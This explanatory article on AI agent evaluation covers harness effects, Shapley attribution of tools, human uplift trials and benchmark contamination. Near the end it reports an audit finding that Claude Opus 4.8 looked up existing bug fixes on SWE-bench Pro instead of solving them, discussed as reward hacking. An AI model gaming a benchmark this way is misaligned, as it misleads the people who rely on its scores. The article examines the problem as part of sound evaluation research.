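Both sets of figures can come from the same scores because what counts as noise differs between the two rankings. When a harness happens to suit its model, the resulting advantage is signal for someone choosing a system to install, but noise for someone ranking models, who wants differences that persist in other harnesses.

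The formula for ranking models shows what would help. Suppose that each model attempts *T* tasks in each of *H* harnesses. Then

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *A*/*T* + *B*/*H* + *C*/(*T* × *H*)),

where *M* is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, *A* measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, *B* measures how much they differ in which harnesses suit them, and *C* is the remaining noise. The harness effect itself is missing from the formula, because a harness that adds the same amount to every model leaves their order unchanged.

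Adding tasks shrinks *A*/*T* and *C*/(*T* × *H*), but it does nothing to *B*/*H*. With infinitely many tasks, reliability reaches only

*M* / (*M* + *B*/*H*).

Here is an invented case in which *M* = 1, *A* = 2, *B* = 1 and *C* = 3.3:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |

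Doubling the number of tasks barely improves the reliability of model rankings, while using the same 200 runs to add two harnesses improves it more than even an unlimited number of tasks would. Hardy and colleagues estimate that on the real benchmarks, infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

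Adding benchmarks can improve reliability even when adding tasks can't, because some models do unusually well on one particular benchmark and those advantages average out across several. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over the nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The harness estimates are less certain than the formula makes them appear. Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and most models didn't run in all of them. On the programming benchmark USACO, 13 models produced only 14 model-harness pairs, so at most one model ran in both harnesses. One model provides little evidence of how much the best harness varies between models, so that estimate depends heavily on statistical assumptions.

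Hardy and colleagues also calculated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the models would agree. Agreement was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577). It was highest, at 0.852, on CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of the benchmark on which GPT-5.4 lost 33 points when moved to CORE-Agent. Such a large loss is compatible with high agreement if the 34 models in the HAL data differ widely in ability, since harnesses can easily rank models in the same order when they are far apart. This reliability, like a variance share, depends on which models are tested, and Hardy and colleagues recommend recalculating it when the set changes.

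### Several tools at once

A crossed design can also treat each tool as a separate factor that is on or off. Two tools have four combinations, five have 32 and ten have 1,024, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Testing them all shows what each tool adds to every possible set of the others, whereas removing one tool at a time from the complete system shows only what each adds when all the others are present.

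The Shapley value reduces all these differences to one number per tool. If the parts are added one at a time, each can be credited with the change in the score when it is added. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the calculator example, averaging the two orders gives the model 30 points and the calculator 40.

Five tools can be added in 120 orders, but calculating their Shapley values takes only 32 scores, one for each combination of tools. For each tool, the calculation averages what it adds to sets of each size, from none of the other tools to all four, and then averages those five results. The Shapley values always add up to the score with all five tools minus the score with none, so they avoid the double counting that comes from adding up separate ablations.

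*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers commonly add to agents: instructions to plan, access to tools, a working memory, instructions to reason step by step, and a prompt to reflect after each step. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and GSM8K. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
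|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |
| Sum | +0.164 | +0.240 |

Tool use contributes the most on both benchmarks. On HotpotQA its contribution exceeds the total gain because planning and memory lower the score, an effect Liu calls cross-component interference. Over ten repetitions on HotpotQA, the agent with tools alone averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five components averaged 0.177, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. On GSM8K, the best combination (tools, step-by-step reasoning and reflection) scored 0.43, against 0.24 for all five components.

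Liu stresses that some smaller set of components matched or beat the complete set in every setting tested. That isn't strong evidence by itself, since at least one of the 31 other sets would usually beat the complete set by chance. The ten repetitions on HotpotQA are better evidence, and the result still holds, narrowly, without the run in which Liu first noticed it. The interference also weakened in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B the best set beat the complete one by 19%, which could be chance, and in Claude Haiku 4.5 the number of components made almost no difference.

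The agent with all five components scored 0.240 on GSM8K, and the Shapley values in the table also add up to 0.240, so the agent with no components must have scored about zero. Yet in the experiment with the placebo calculator, a smaller model solved 85% of problems from the same benchmark by plain reasoning. Something in Liu's set-up, perhaps the limit of 256 tokens per step, probably kept the bare agent from giving answers that the grader could mark. The value of tool use would then include the gain from fixing that problem.

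A Shapley value also averages over sets of components that a developer would never build. Adding reflection to an agent that already had tools lowered the ten-run average from 0.233 to 0.193, although reflection's Shapley value of +0.004 on HotpotQA suggests that it is harmless. With the 70B model, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. The developer needs the result for the system at hand, but the Shapley value averages it with 15 others.

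Shapley values also depend on what the experimenter scores. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) calculates them for an agent's tools on a single question, sampling about half of the tool combinations to save money. It scores each combination by how close in meaning the agent's answer is to its answer with all the tools. The method therefore needs no answer key, but it measures each tool's influence on the answer rather than whether the answer is correct.

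Suppose an agent correctly answers 33 to a sum without a calculator, but answers 34 with a faulty one. AgentSHAP uses 34 as the reference answer, so it counts removing the calculator as a loss and gives the faulty tool a high score. In one of Horovicz's own test questions, (5 + 6) × 3, the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. The model, GPT-4o-mini, can almost certainly do that calculation alone, so most of this score probably reflects changes in the wording of the answer.

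Horovicz checked the method by removing the highest-scoring tool, which lowered similarity by 0.67, and the lowest-scoring one, which lowered it by 0.05. This check uses the same similarity measure, so it can't detect the problem. Horovicz acknowledges that the scores also don't show when two tools work better together than either does alone.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, scored combinations by whether the agent completed the task. They also applied the method to the model instead of the tools. At first, the small model Llama3-8B did all four of the agent's jobs (planning, reasoning, acting and reflecting). They then gave a stronger model each of the 16 possible sets of these jobs and calculated how much of the improvement came from each job.

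The job in which a better model helps most depends on the task. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all four jobs raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 18.0% to 83.4%, and acting, which includes calling the tools, was credited with 44 of the 65 points gained. On operating system tasks, it raised accuracy from 1.0% to 60.8%, and reasoning was credited with 46 of the 60 points.

Yang and colleagues then built mixed agents by giving each job to the model with the highest Shapley value for it. The mixed agent beat the best single model in four of the seven task types and tied in two. On mathematics it scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B doing all four jobs scored 86.6%. Each Shapley value came from runs in which the model shared the jobs only with Llama3-8B, so it did not measure how well that model would work with the others in the mix.

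## What do people with the same tools show?

Every cell in a crossed table contains a model, but an experimenter can also include people, either in place of the model or alongside it. Most people who work in offices or laboratories already have a search engine and specialist software, so they want to know how much a model adds to those tools.

### Four arms and what each pair compares

Return to the 100 invented word problems, on which the stronger model scored 90% with a calculator. Suppose the experimenter also recruits some adults and gets these scores:

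| Arm | Score |
|---|---|
| People with a calculator | 80% |
| People with a calculator and the model | 94% |
| The model with a calculator, no person | 90% |
| People confined to the model's own interface | 70% |

In the last arm, people use the calculator under the same conditions as the model. They read the same description of it, type each request in the required format, read the result as text and have the same limit on calls.

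| Comparison | Difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| People with calculator and model, against people with calculator | 14 points | How much does the model add for people who already have the tool? |
| People with calculator and model, against the model with calculator | 4 points | How much do people add to the model? |
| The model with calculator, against people in the model's interface | 20 points | Does the model operate this tool better than a person would? |
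| People with calculator, against people in the model's interface | 10 points | How much does the interface hold people back? |
| The model with calculator, against people with calculator | 10 points | Who does the job better, each in their usual way? |

The 14 points measure how much the model adds to what these people can already do, which is different from its share of the 90% it scores alone. When it works alone, the model turns all the problems into arithmetic. The people in the experiment already do that themselves, so the model helps only where they go wrong. The same model might add 60 points for children who score 20% with a calculator.

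Researchers usually call the first difference "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring harmful uplift, which they define as how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Under that definition, the control group must have the conventional tools.

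Control groups vary a lot. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. Some had given the control group only basic internet search, while others had given it human experts or different software. A model may add a great deal for people who have only a search engine but nothing for people who can consult an expert, so an uplift figure means little without a description of the control group's tools.

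### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Models do well on written biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help inexperienced people gain laboratory skills with harmful uses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two arms. The 76 people in the control arm had the internet, and the other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on the same five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who graded the results did not know which arm each person was in.

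The researchers worked hard to keep AI out of the control arm. Participants could go online only on laptops and phones that the study supplied, and only during sessions. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now show. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the firewalls also blocked email and messaging. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 control participants admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

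| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is the outcome the researchers chose in advance, and it shows no benefit from the models. But only nine people completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the completion rate.

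The difference in the second row has a P value of 0.059, from a one-sided test, which can detect only differences in the models' favor. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.1. The gap was larger among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but this comparison is less reliable because it excludes people based on what they did after assignment. The pooled estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers designed it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

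How far people got is more informative than the completion rates. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the share of people who completed the step was higher in the model arm for 21 of them. A statistical model gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped people get further. So the models probably helped people get started and make progress, but did not clearly help them finish.

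*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a pilot study that such research should describe in detail how people's work changes and give up on formal tests of whether uplift occurred. The 22 steps support describing the changes in detail, but giving up on formal tests goes too far. Without a randomized control group, nobody could say whether the model arm's progress came from the models or from eight weeks of practice.

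### A written test gives a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, found a large benefit. The study gave biology novices eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered many questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, worked on coding and design problems, and each had either models or only the internet throughout.

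Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. The 3.4-fold increase is still well above the laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42, and above the top of that estimate's interval.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. In the written study, the answer is text, which a model can produce and a novice can copy. In the laboratory, the novice still has to understand the text and carry out its advice by hand. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests they needed to see the techniques done. The models also gave wrong answers on one task that required detailed analysis, and people without training may not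 notice such errors.

Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants may also have been less skilled at using the models. Some people in the written study had experience testing models or writing prompts, while those in the laboratory trial had a four-hour introduction. In the trial's model arm, 40% of participants never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did not do measurably better on the task where this could be checked.

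One problem set in the written study showed no benefit from using a model, with the internet-only group averaging 0.582 and the model group 0.534. Everyone had received the published paper on which the problem was based, so nobody needed a model to find it. The researchers think this removed most of the models' advantage, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer. If the paper explains the result, giving the control group one more useful document can eliminate uplift.

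### When the person makes the system worse

The written study also tested models without a person, so we can measure what the novices added. On two of the problem sets, the best model alone scored 0.492 and 0.605, while novices with access to models scored 0.253 and 0.422. The novices scored 24 and 18 points lower than the best model, whereas people in the invented example added 4 points to the model's score. The novices could have matched the best model by copying its answers if they had known which model to trust.

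That condition matters because the researchers identified the best model from the results, which the novices couldn't do. The novices did better than the average model. On another set, they scored 0.413 and the average model scored 0.411.

On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. The gap could also have two other explanations. The novices could search the web, whereas the models seem to have answered from a single prompt with no search engine, so the comparison can't separate the person's contribution from the search engine's. Some participants also found questions from this test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

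Experts can add more than novices. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), a test of office tasks that involve many related files, 20 specialists who could use agents as assistants outscored fully autonomous agents at every level of difficulty. The paper attributes this to the specialists' ability to see how the files relate to one another. But it did not test specialists without agents, so its results don't show how much, if anything, the agents added to the specialists' scores.

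### A twofold speed-up and a three-hour limit

When people and agents both nearly always succeed, scores can't measure uplift, but time still can. Nadgir and colleagues, whose crossed experiment on CORE-Bench found that the best harness for one model was the worst for another, also ran a small trial with people. Five of the paper's authors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers in machine learning and social science. Each attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with GPT-5.4 in the Codex CLI harness, for 50 sessions in all. In the manual sessions, they could search the web but not use AI, including AI summaries in search results.

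Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as assisted ones. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions hit a three-hour limit before producing a result, and none of the assisted sessions did.

The three-hour limit can lower the measured speed-up. Suppose that five manual sessions would have taken 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 6 hours, an average of 2.6. With the limit, the last one counts as 3 hours and the average falls to 2. If assisted sessions average one hour, the measured speed-up is 2-fold instead of 2.6-fold. If the person would never have succeeded on the last paper, no ratio of times describes the gain properly, and it is more informative to report that 80% of manual sessions and all of the assisted ones finished within three hours.

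People also did little of the work in the assisted arm. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the person only started the agent. The factor of 2.11 therefore comes mostly from an agent working faster than a person, not from the two working well together. It may also understate the saving in human effort, since people can do other things while the agent runs.

The researchers also had no verified answers, so they measured how long people took but not whether the reproductions were right. The five participants had co-written the paper, so they knew what the study was testing, and they couldn't be blind to whether they had an agent. The trial estimates the speed-up for five data scientists on papers that need less than 45 minutes of computing, and it is too small to show whether the gain differs between fields.

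### Developers who were slower than they thought

The best-known trial with software developers found the opposite effect. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, worked with 16 developers at METR's expense. The developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect is

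change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the researchers corrected for task difficulty because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take.

Because the developers described each task before the coin flip, the flip could not affect how they defined it. This avoids a weakness of trials that count lines of code or finished pieces of work, since AI can make code longer or split a job into more pieces without getting more done.

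The developers had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Economists predicted a speed-up of 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) published its own survey of AI users in May and describes surveys as useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions.

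Becker and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to the developers' deep knowledge of large, old projects, which left AI little to contribute. They found no sign that inexperience with Cursor explained it. 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. The trial can't separate Claude's contribution from Cursor's, because the developers received both. A better harness around the same model might have produced a different result.

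### When people refuse the control arm

METR started a larger trial of newer AI tools in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The results, published in February (METR, 2026), lean towards a speed-up. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers from the first trial (interval for the change in time −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for another reason.

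Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they withheld tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI arm.

Randomization doesn't fix this, because developers removed the tasks before the coin flip. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on six and 60% on the other four. The average saving is 30%. If the developer holds back those four, the trial correctly measures a saving of 10% on the tasks it received. METR therefore regards its estimates as probable lower bounds, although it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some developers off.

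The first trial already had this problem to some degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended tasks that were hard to describe in advance.

METR is considering several remedies, each with a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks stops developers from holding tasks back, but those tasks are less realistic than the developers' own work. Assigning each developer to one arm for the whole trial also removes the temptation to hold tasks back, but even more people may refuse to take part if they risk going without AI throughout. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to accept the no-AI arm.

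The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests dropping the no-AI arm and comparing people who have an older model with people who have a newer one. Participants would probably accept this more readily. But this design measures what the upgrade adds for people who already use AI, so it can't show what AI adds in total.

### People who ignore their assignment

Even people who accept their arm may not stick to it. In METR's first trial, screen recordings showed that developers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and the researchers found 3 cases of forbidden use in 54 recordings. Both kinds of behavior make the arms more alike. If using AI has the same effect on everyone, then

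measured difference = effect of using AI × (share who use it in the AI arm − share who use it in the control arm).

With the recorded rates, the bracket is 0.836 − 0.056 = 0.78, so the measured 19% slowdown would correspond to roughly 24% on the tasks where permission determined whether developers used AI. The 24% is rough because developers presumably skipped AI where they expected it to be least useful. The 19% is the slowdown when developers were allowed to use AI.

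Control participants can also encounter AI by accident. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, notes that search engines and web pages increasingly contain AI output. It also notes that people can use a chatbot after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial can rarely get the drug elsewhere. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommend restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two arms, and an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

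How strictly a control group should exclude AI depends on what the study is meant to measure. Hong and colleagues blocked AI search summaries, so their control group shows what people can do with a version of the internet that most users no longer have. METR allowed ordinary search engines, including any AI inside them, so its control group is closer to how developers without a coding assistant work today. Comparison with the first kind of control group measures everything that AI adds, while comparison with the second measures what the assistant adds to the AI that people would encounter anyway.

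Participants' skill with AI is harder to control. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expects little uplift for a complete beginner but thinks the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Another notes that safety researchers often want to know how well people will do with a model in a few years, while a trial measures how well they do with it now. Training every participant beforehand, as the laboratory trial did, narrows the differences in skill but doesn't show how well people will do in a few years.

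The models can also change during a study. The laboratory participants got access to two new models in the last few weeks of the trial, so its result describes a changing set of models. Another problem is that participants know whether they have AI. An experimenter can give a model a calculator that returns nothing, but Zhang and colleagues observe that no placebo exists for a chatbot, so some of the measured effect may come from what participants expect AI to do for them.

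### People in the agent's own environment

Benchmark designers use people differently, as a baseline for an agent working alone. For this comparison, the person and the agent need the same task, environment, time and grader.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) comes close to giving people and an agent the same tools. Its tasks ask an agent to build another AI agent for a business use. Two people attempted each task in the same development environment, with the same simulated customer to question, the same grader and a flexible four-hour limit. They could also use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, so the study compares an agent working alone with people assisted by a model. The agent scored lower than the better of the two people on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either of them.

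That result doesn't establish a human lead, because comparing the agent with the better of two people favors the people. If all three were equally good and differed only by luck, the agent would trail the better person on two tasks out of three and both people on one in three. The paper concludes that neither side is consistently ahead, and two people per task are too few to settle the question.

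Selecting the best human performers afterwards makes the human baseline even harder to match. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) tested agents on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code, and graded their understanding on a seven-point scale. The strongest agents averaged 5.20 on one program and 5.07 on another, against 6.70 and 5.50 for a human reference group made up of the top ten performers from an earlier study. The agents therefore trailed the best human results, which include some good luck, by 1.50 and 0.43 points. An average expert would probably score lower than this group.

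The choice of harness can determine whether an agent outperforms people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), ten professionals and several agents looked for security weaknesses in the same live university network. ARTEMIS, a harness the researchers built, came second overall and beat nine of the ten people. Existing harnesses, including Codex, did worse than most of the people, so the ARTEMIS result can't be attributed to the model alone. The agents also struggled with graphical programs, which people use easily.

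The time limit can also change how agents compare with people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, describes tests of agents from 2024 and 2025 on AI research tasks. The agents beat human experts when time was short and lost when it was long. A single human score would not show this reversal. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for more rigor and transparency in human baselines and offer a checklist of what to report.

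Some benchmarks don't test people in the environment the agents use. *CogArena* (2026) gives agents psychology experiments and takes nearly all its human scores from published studies. It warns that a gap between agents and people could therefore come from its version of the task. Its visual memory test probably uses easier pictures than the original, which makes agents look better than they should, and it removes the deadlines for agents.

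*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts people and agents in the same unfamiliar puzzle environments, without instructions, and counts how many actions each needs. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level gets 25% of the credit. A score of 25% could therefore come from an agent that solves every level but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline.

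The same paper's subtitle attributes results on this benchmark to perception, not planning. People and agents act in the same environment, but agents typically receive each screen as a grid of whole numbers, while people see a colored picture. An experimenter could find out how much of the gap comes from the format by giving people the grid of numbers.

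## What else must be held equal, and how much data is needed?

People and agents see the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in different formats. Two arms with the same model can also differ in format if the harness that supplies a tool changes how the question is presented. An experimenter may then mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the tool. Unequal tuning, unequal budgets, leaked answers and faulty graders can cause similar errors, as can chance when there are too few tasks.

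### A harness that dropped the answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether harnesses make models less safe. Six models answered four safety benchmarks directly and through three harnesses, producing 60,112 graded answers. The pooled share of safe answers was 75.9% with no harness and about 75% with two of the harnesses. The third, map-reduce, lowered it to 68.6%. In map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers.

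Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them into parts usually dropped the answer options. Gringras traced the calls and found the options in 75 of 150 prompts for the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 prompts for answering the parts. Without the options, those calls answered open questions, and the final call had to match their answers to the options.

Gringras then put the options back into every prompt and reran 200 questions about social bias and common misconceptions. The table shows how many of the 200 answers were safe or correct.

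| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together the models lost 173 answers and recovered 103, so the missing options seem to explain about 60% of the apparent harness effect on these questions. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may account for part of the recovery.

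In a separate experiment, Gringras asked 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The open-ended versions scored 19.6 points higher on a test of whether models resist agreeing with the user, and 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model marked the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading. The open-ended versions also scored higher on the bias and misconception questions, where map-reduce scored lower. Map-reduce therefore probably did worse because the question answered was different from the question marked.

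The same fault would spoil a calculator experiment in which the model picks a multiple-choice letter without the tool but submits a number with it. Both arms need the same question, answer format and grader.

### Tuning one arm more than the other

Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model to show what it can do, and a fair comparison needs equal elicitation in the tool-on and tool-off arms. Suppose a search engine adds nothing to a model's score, but an experimenter spends two weeks improving the tool-on prompt and leaves the tool-off prompt as a first draft. The tool-on arm will probably score higher, and the difference will be wrongly attributed to the search engine.

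Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, shows how large the false gain could be. Rodionov ran four versions of an agent on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, with the same model, the same general tools and the same information about the games:

- **Plain.** The prompt tells the model to keep working until it finishes.
- **Stop and report.** The prompt tells the model to stop and report when it is unsure. No person reads the report. A script reminds the model of its goal, suggests rereading the game's description and tells it to continue.
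- **Scripted restarts.** The script also restarts a lost game, which the description had already told the model to do.
- **Specialized.** A harness built for these games sorts the records by level and attempt, and requires the model to keep a written account of how each game works.

| Model and reasoning effort | Plain | Stop and report | Scripted restarts | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
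| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Changing one instruction raised the score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and the specialized harness raised it by 8 to 26. If the specialized harness had also included a new tool, a researcher making an ordinary before-and-after comparison could have attributed the whole gain to the tool.

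Rodionov developed the stop-and-report instruction on ARC-AGI-3, and it had a smaller effect elsewhere. It changed results by −0.2 to +5.2 points on maze games not used to choose it, and by −1.5 to +2.3 points on Terminal-Bench. Some of the benefit of tuning may therefore be specific to the tuning tasks, so experimenters should tune on tasks that don't appear in the test.

It is fairer to allow each arm the same number of prompt drafts on the same practice tasks, and to report that number. Giving both arms an identical prompt doesn't ensure a fair comparison, as Qwen3-VL's losses under a ban on its crop tool showed.

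### The same tokens or the same money

Stop and report also cost 2% to 52% more than the plain version on ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov can't tell how much of the improvement came from better guidance and how much from extra computing. Dropping the expensive runs wouldn't separate the two, because an agent that reaches more levels has more of the game to play, which also raises its cost.

Tools usually increase token use, since the model reads each result and often rereads the whole history at every turn. Giving both arms the same token limit doesn't guarantee that they use the same number. A tool-off arm that stops early can use the remaining tokens for longer reasoning or several attempts, like the control with eight attempts in Lean.

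Experimenters can match tokens, turns, time or money across arms, and the choice can affect which arm is favored. A limit on turns favors an agent that does more in each turn, and a limit on time favors a model on faster servers. Matching money differs from matching tokens because token prices vary widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10, so the same spending on input lets Gemini read 150 times as many tokens.

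Prices also differ within one model, because providers charge less for text that they have recently processed and stored, or cached. Rodionov counts cost as

cost = cached input ÷ 60 + other input ÷ 6 + output.

Suppose two agents each read 1.2 million tokens and write 20,000. If 90% of the first agent's input is cached, its cost is 18,000 + 20,000 + 20,000 = 58,000 units. If none of the second agent's input is cached, its cost is 200,000 + 20,000 = 220,000 units, nearly four times as much for the same number of tokens.

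In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) calculated that one programming job cost $0.08 per run in the harness Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, with the same model on the same servers. Most of the difference came from caching. An experimenter who switches harness to add a tool may therefore change the cost twentyfold for reasons unrelated to the tool.

An equal-token rule suits a researcher who wants to know which model makes better use of the same text, while an equal-cost rule suits a buyer. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against both token use and cost. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

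### When the search tool finds the answers

A search engine can find a benchmark's answers as well as the knowledge needed to work them out. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose searches they could inspect.

On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent scored 72.5% with search off and 87.3% with it on. With search on, it retrieved content containing both the question and its answer for 507 of the 2,089 questions (24%). It got about 95% of those right and about 85% of the others. If the leaked questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, leakage accounts for about 2.5 of the 15 points gained from search.

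Wang and colleagues put the largest inflation at 4 points, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That figure appears to be the gap between the overall score of 24.8% and the 20.8% on questions whose searches returned no benchmark-related site. Finding the actual answer can explain at most 2 of those points, because the agent did so on only 3 of the 149 questions.

How often answers leak doesn't reliably predict how much the score rises. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it had little to gain from copying. Limiting the agent to reputable sources may not prevent leaks. Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the biomedical database PubMed, found none of the MedQA answers but 78% of the answers to PubMedQA,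 whose questions come from PubMed articles.

Coding benchmarks built from old bugs have the same problem, because the real repair is often online or in the project's history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a study by Cursor, the code editor company, in which an automated audit classed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro as looked up instead of worked out. According to a summary by the software company Hyrax (2026), Opus 4.8's score fell 14 points when Cursor deleted the project history and blocked most of the web, while GPT-5.5's fell 1 point.

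Opus 4.8 almost certainly scored above 22% before the restrictions, so the tasks whose repairs it looked up accounted for more than 14 points of its score. It could therefore solve some of those tasks without looking up the repair. The restrictions also block legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so the 14 points may not all be leakage. In a crossed table, this leak would look like a 13-point interaction, as if web access suited Opus better than GPT-5.5.

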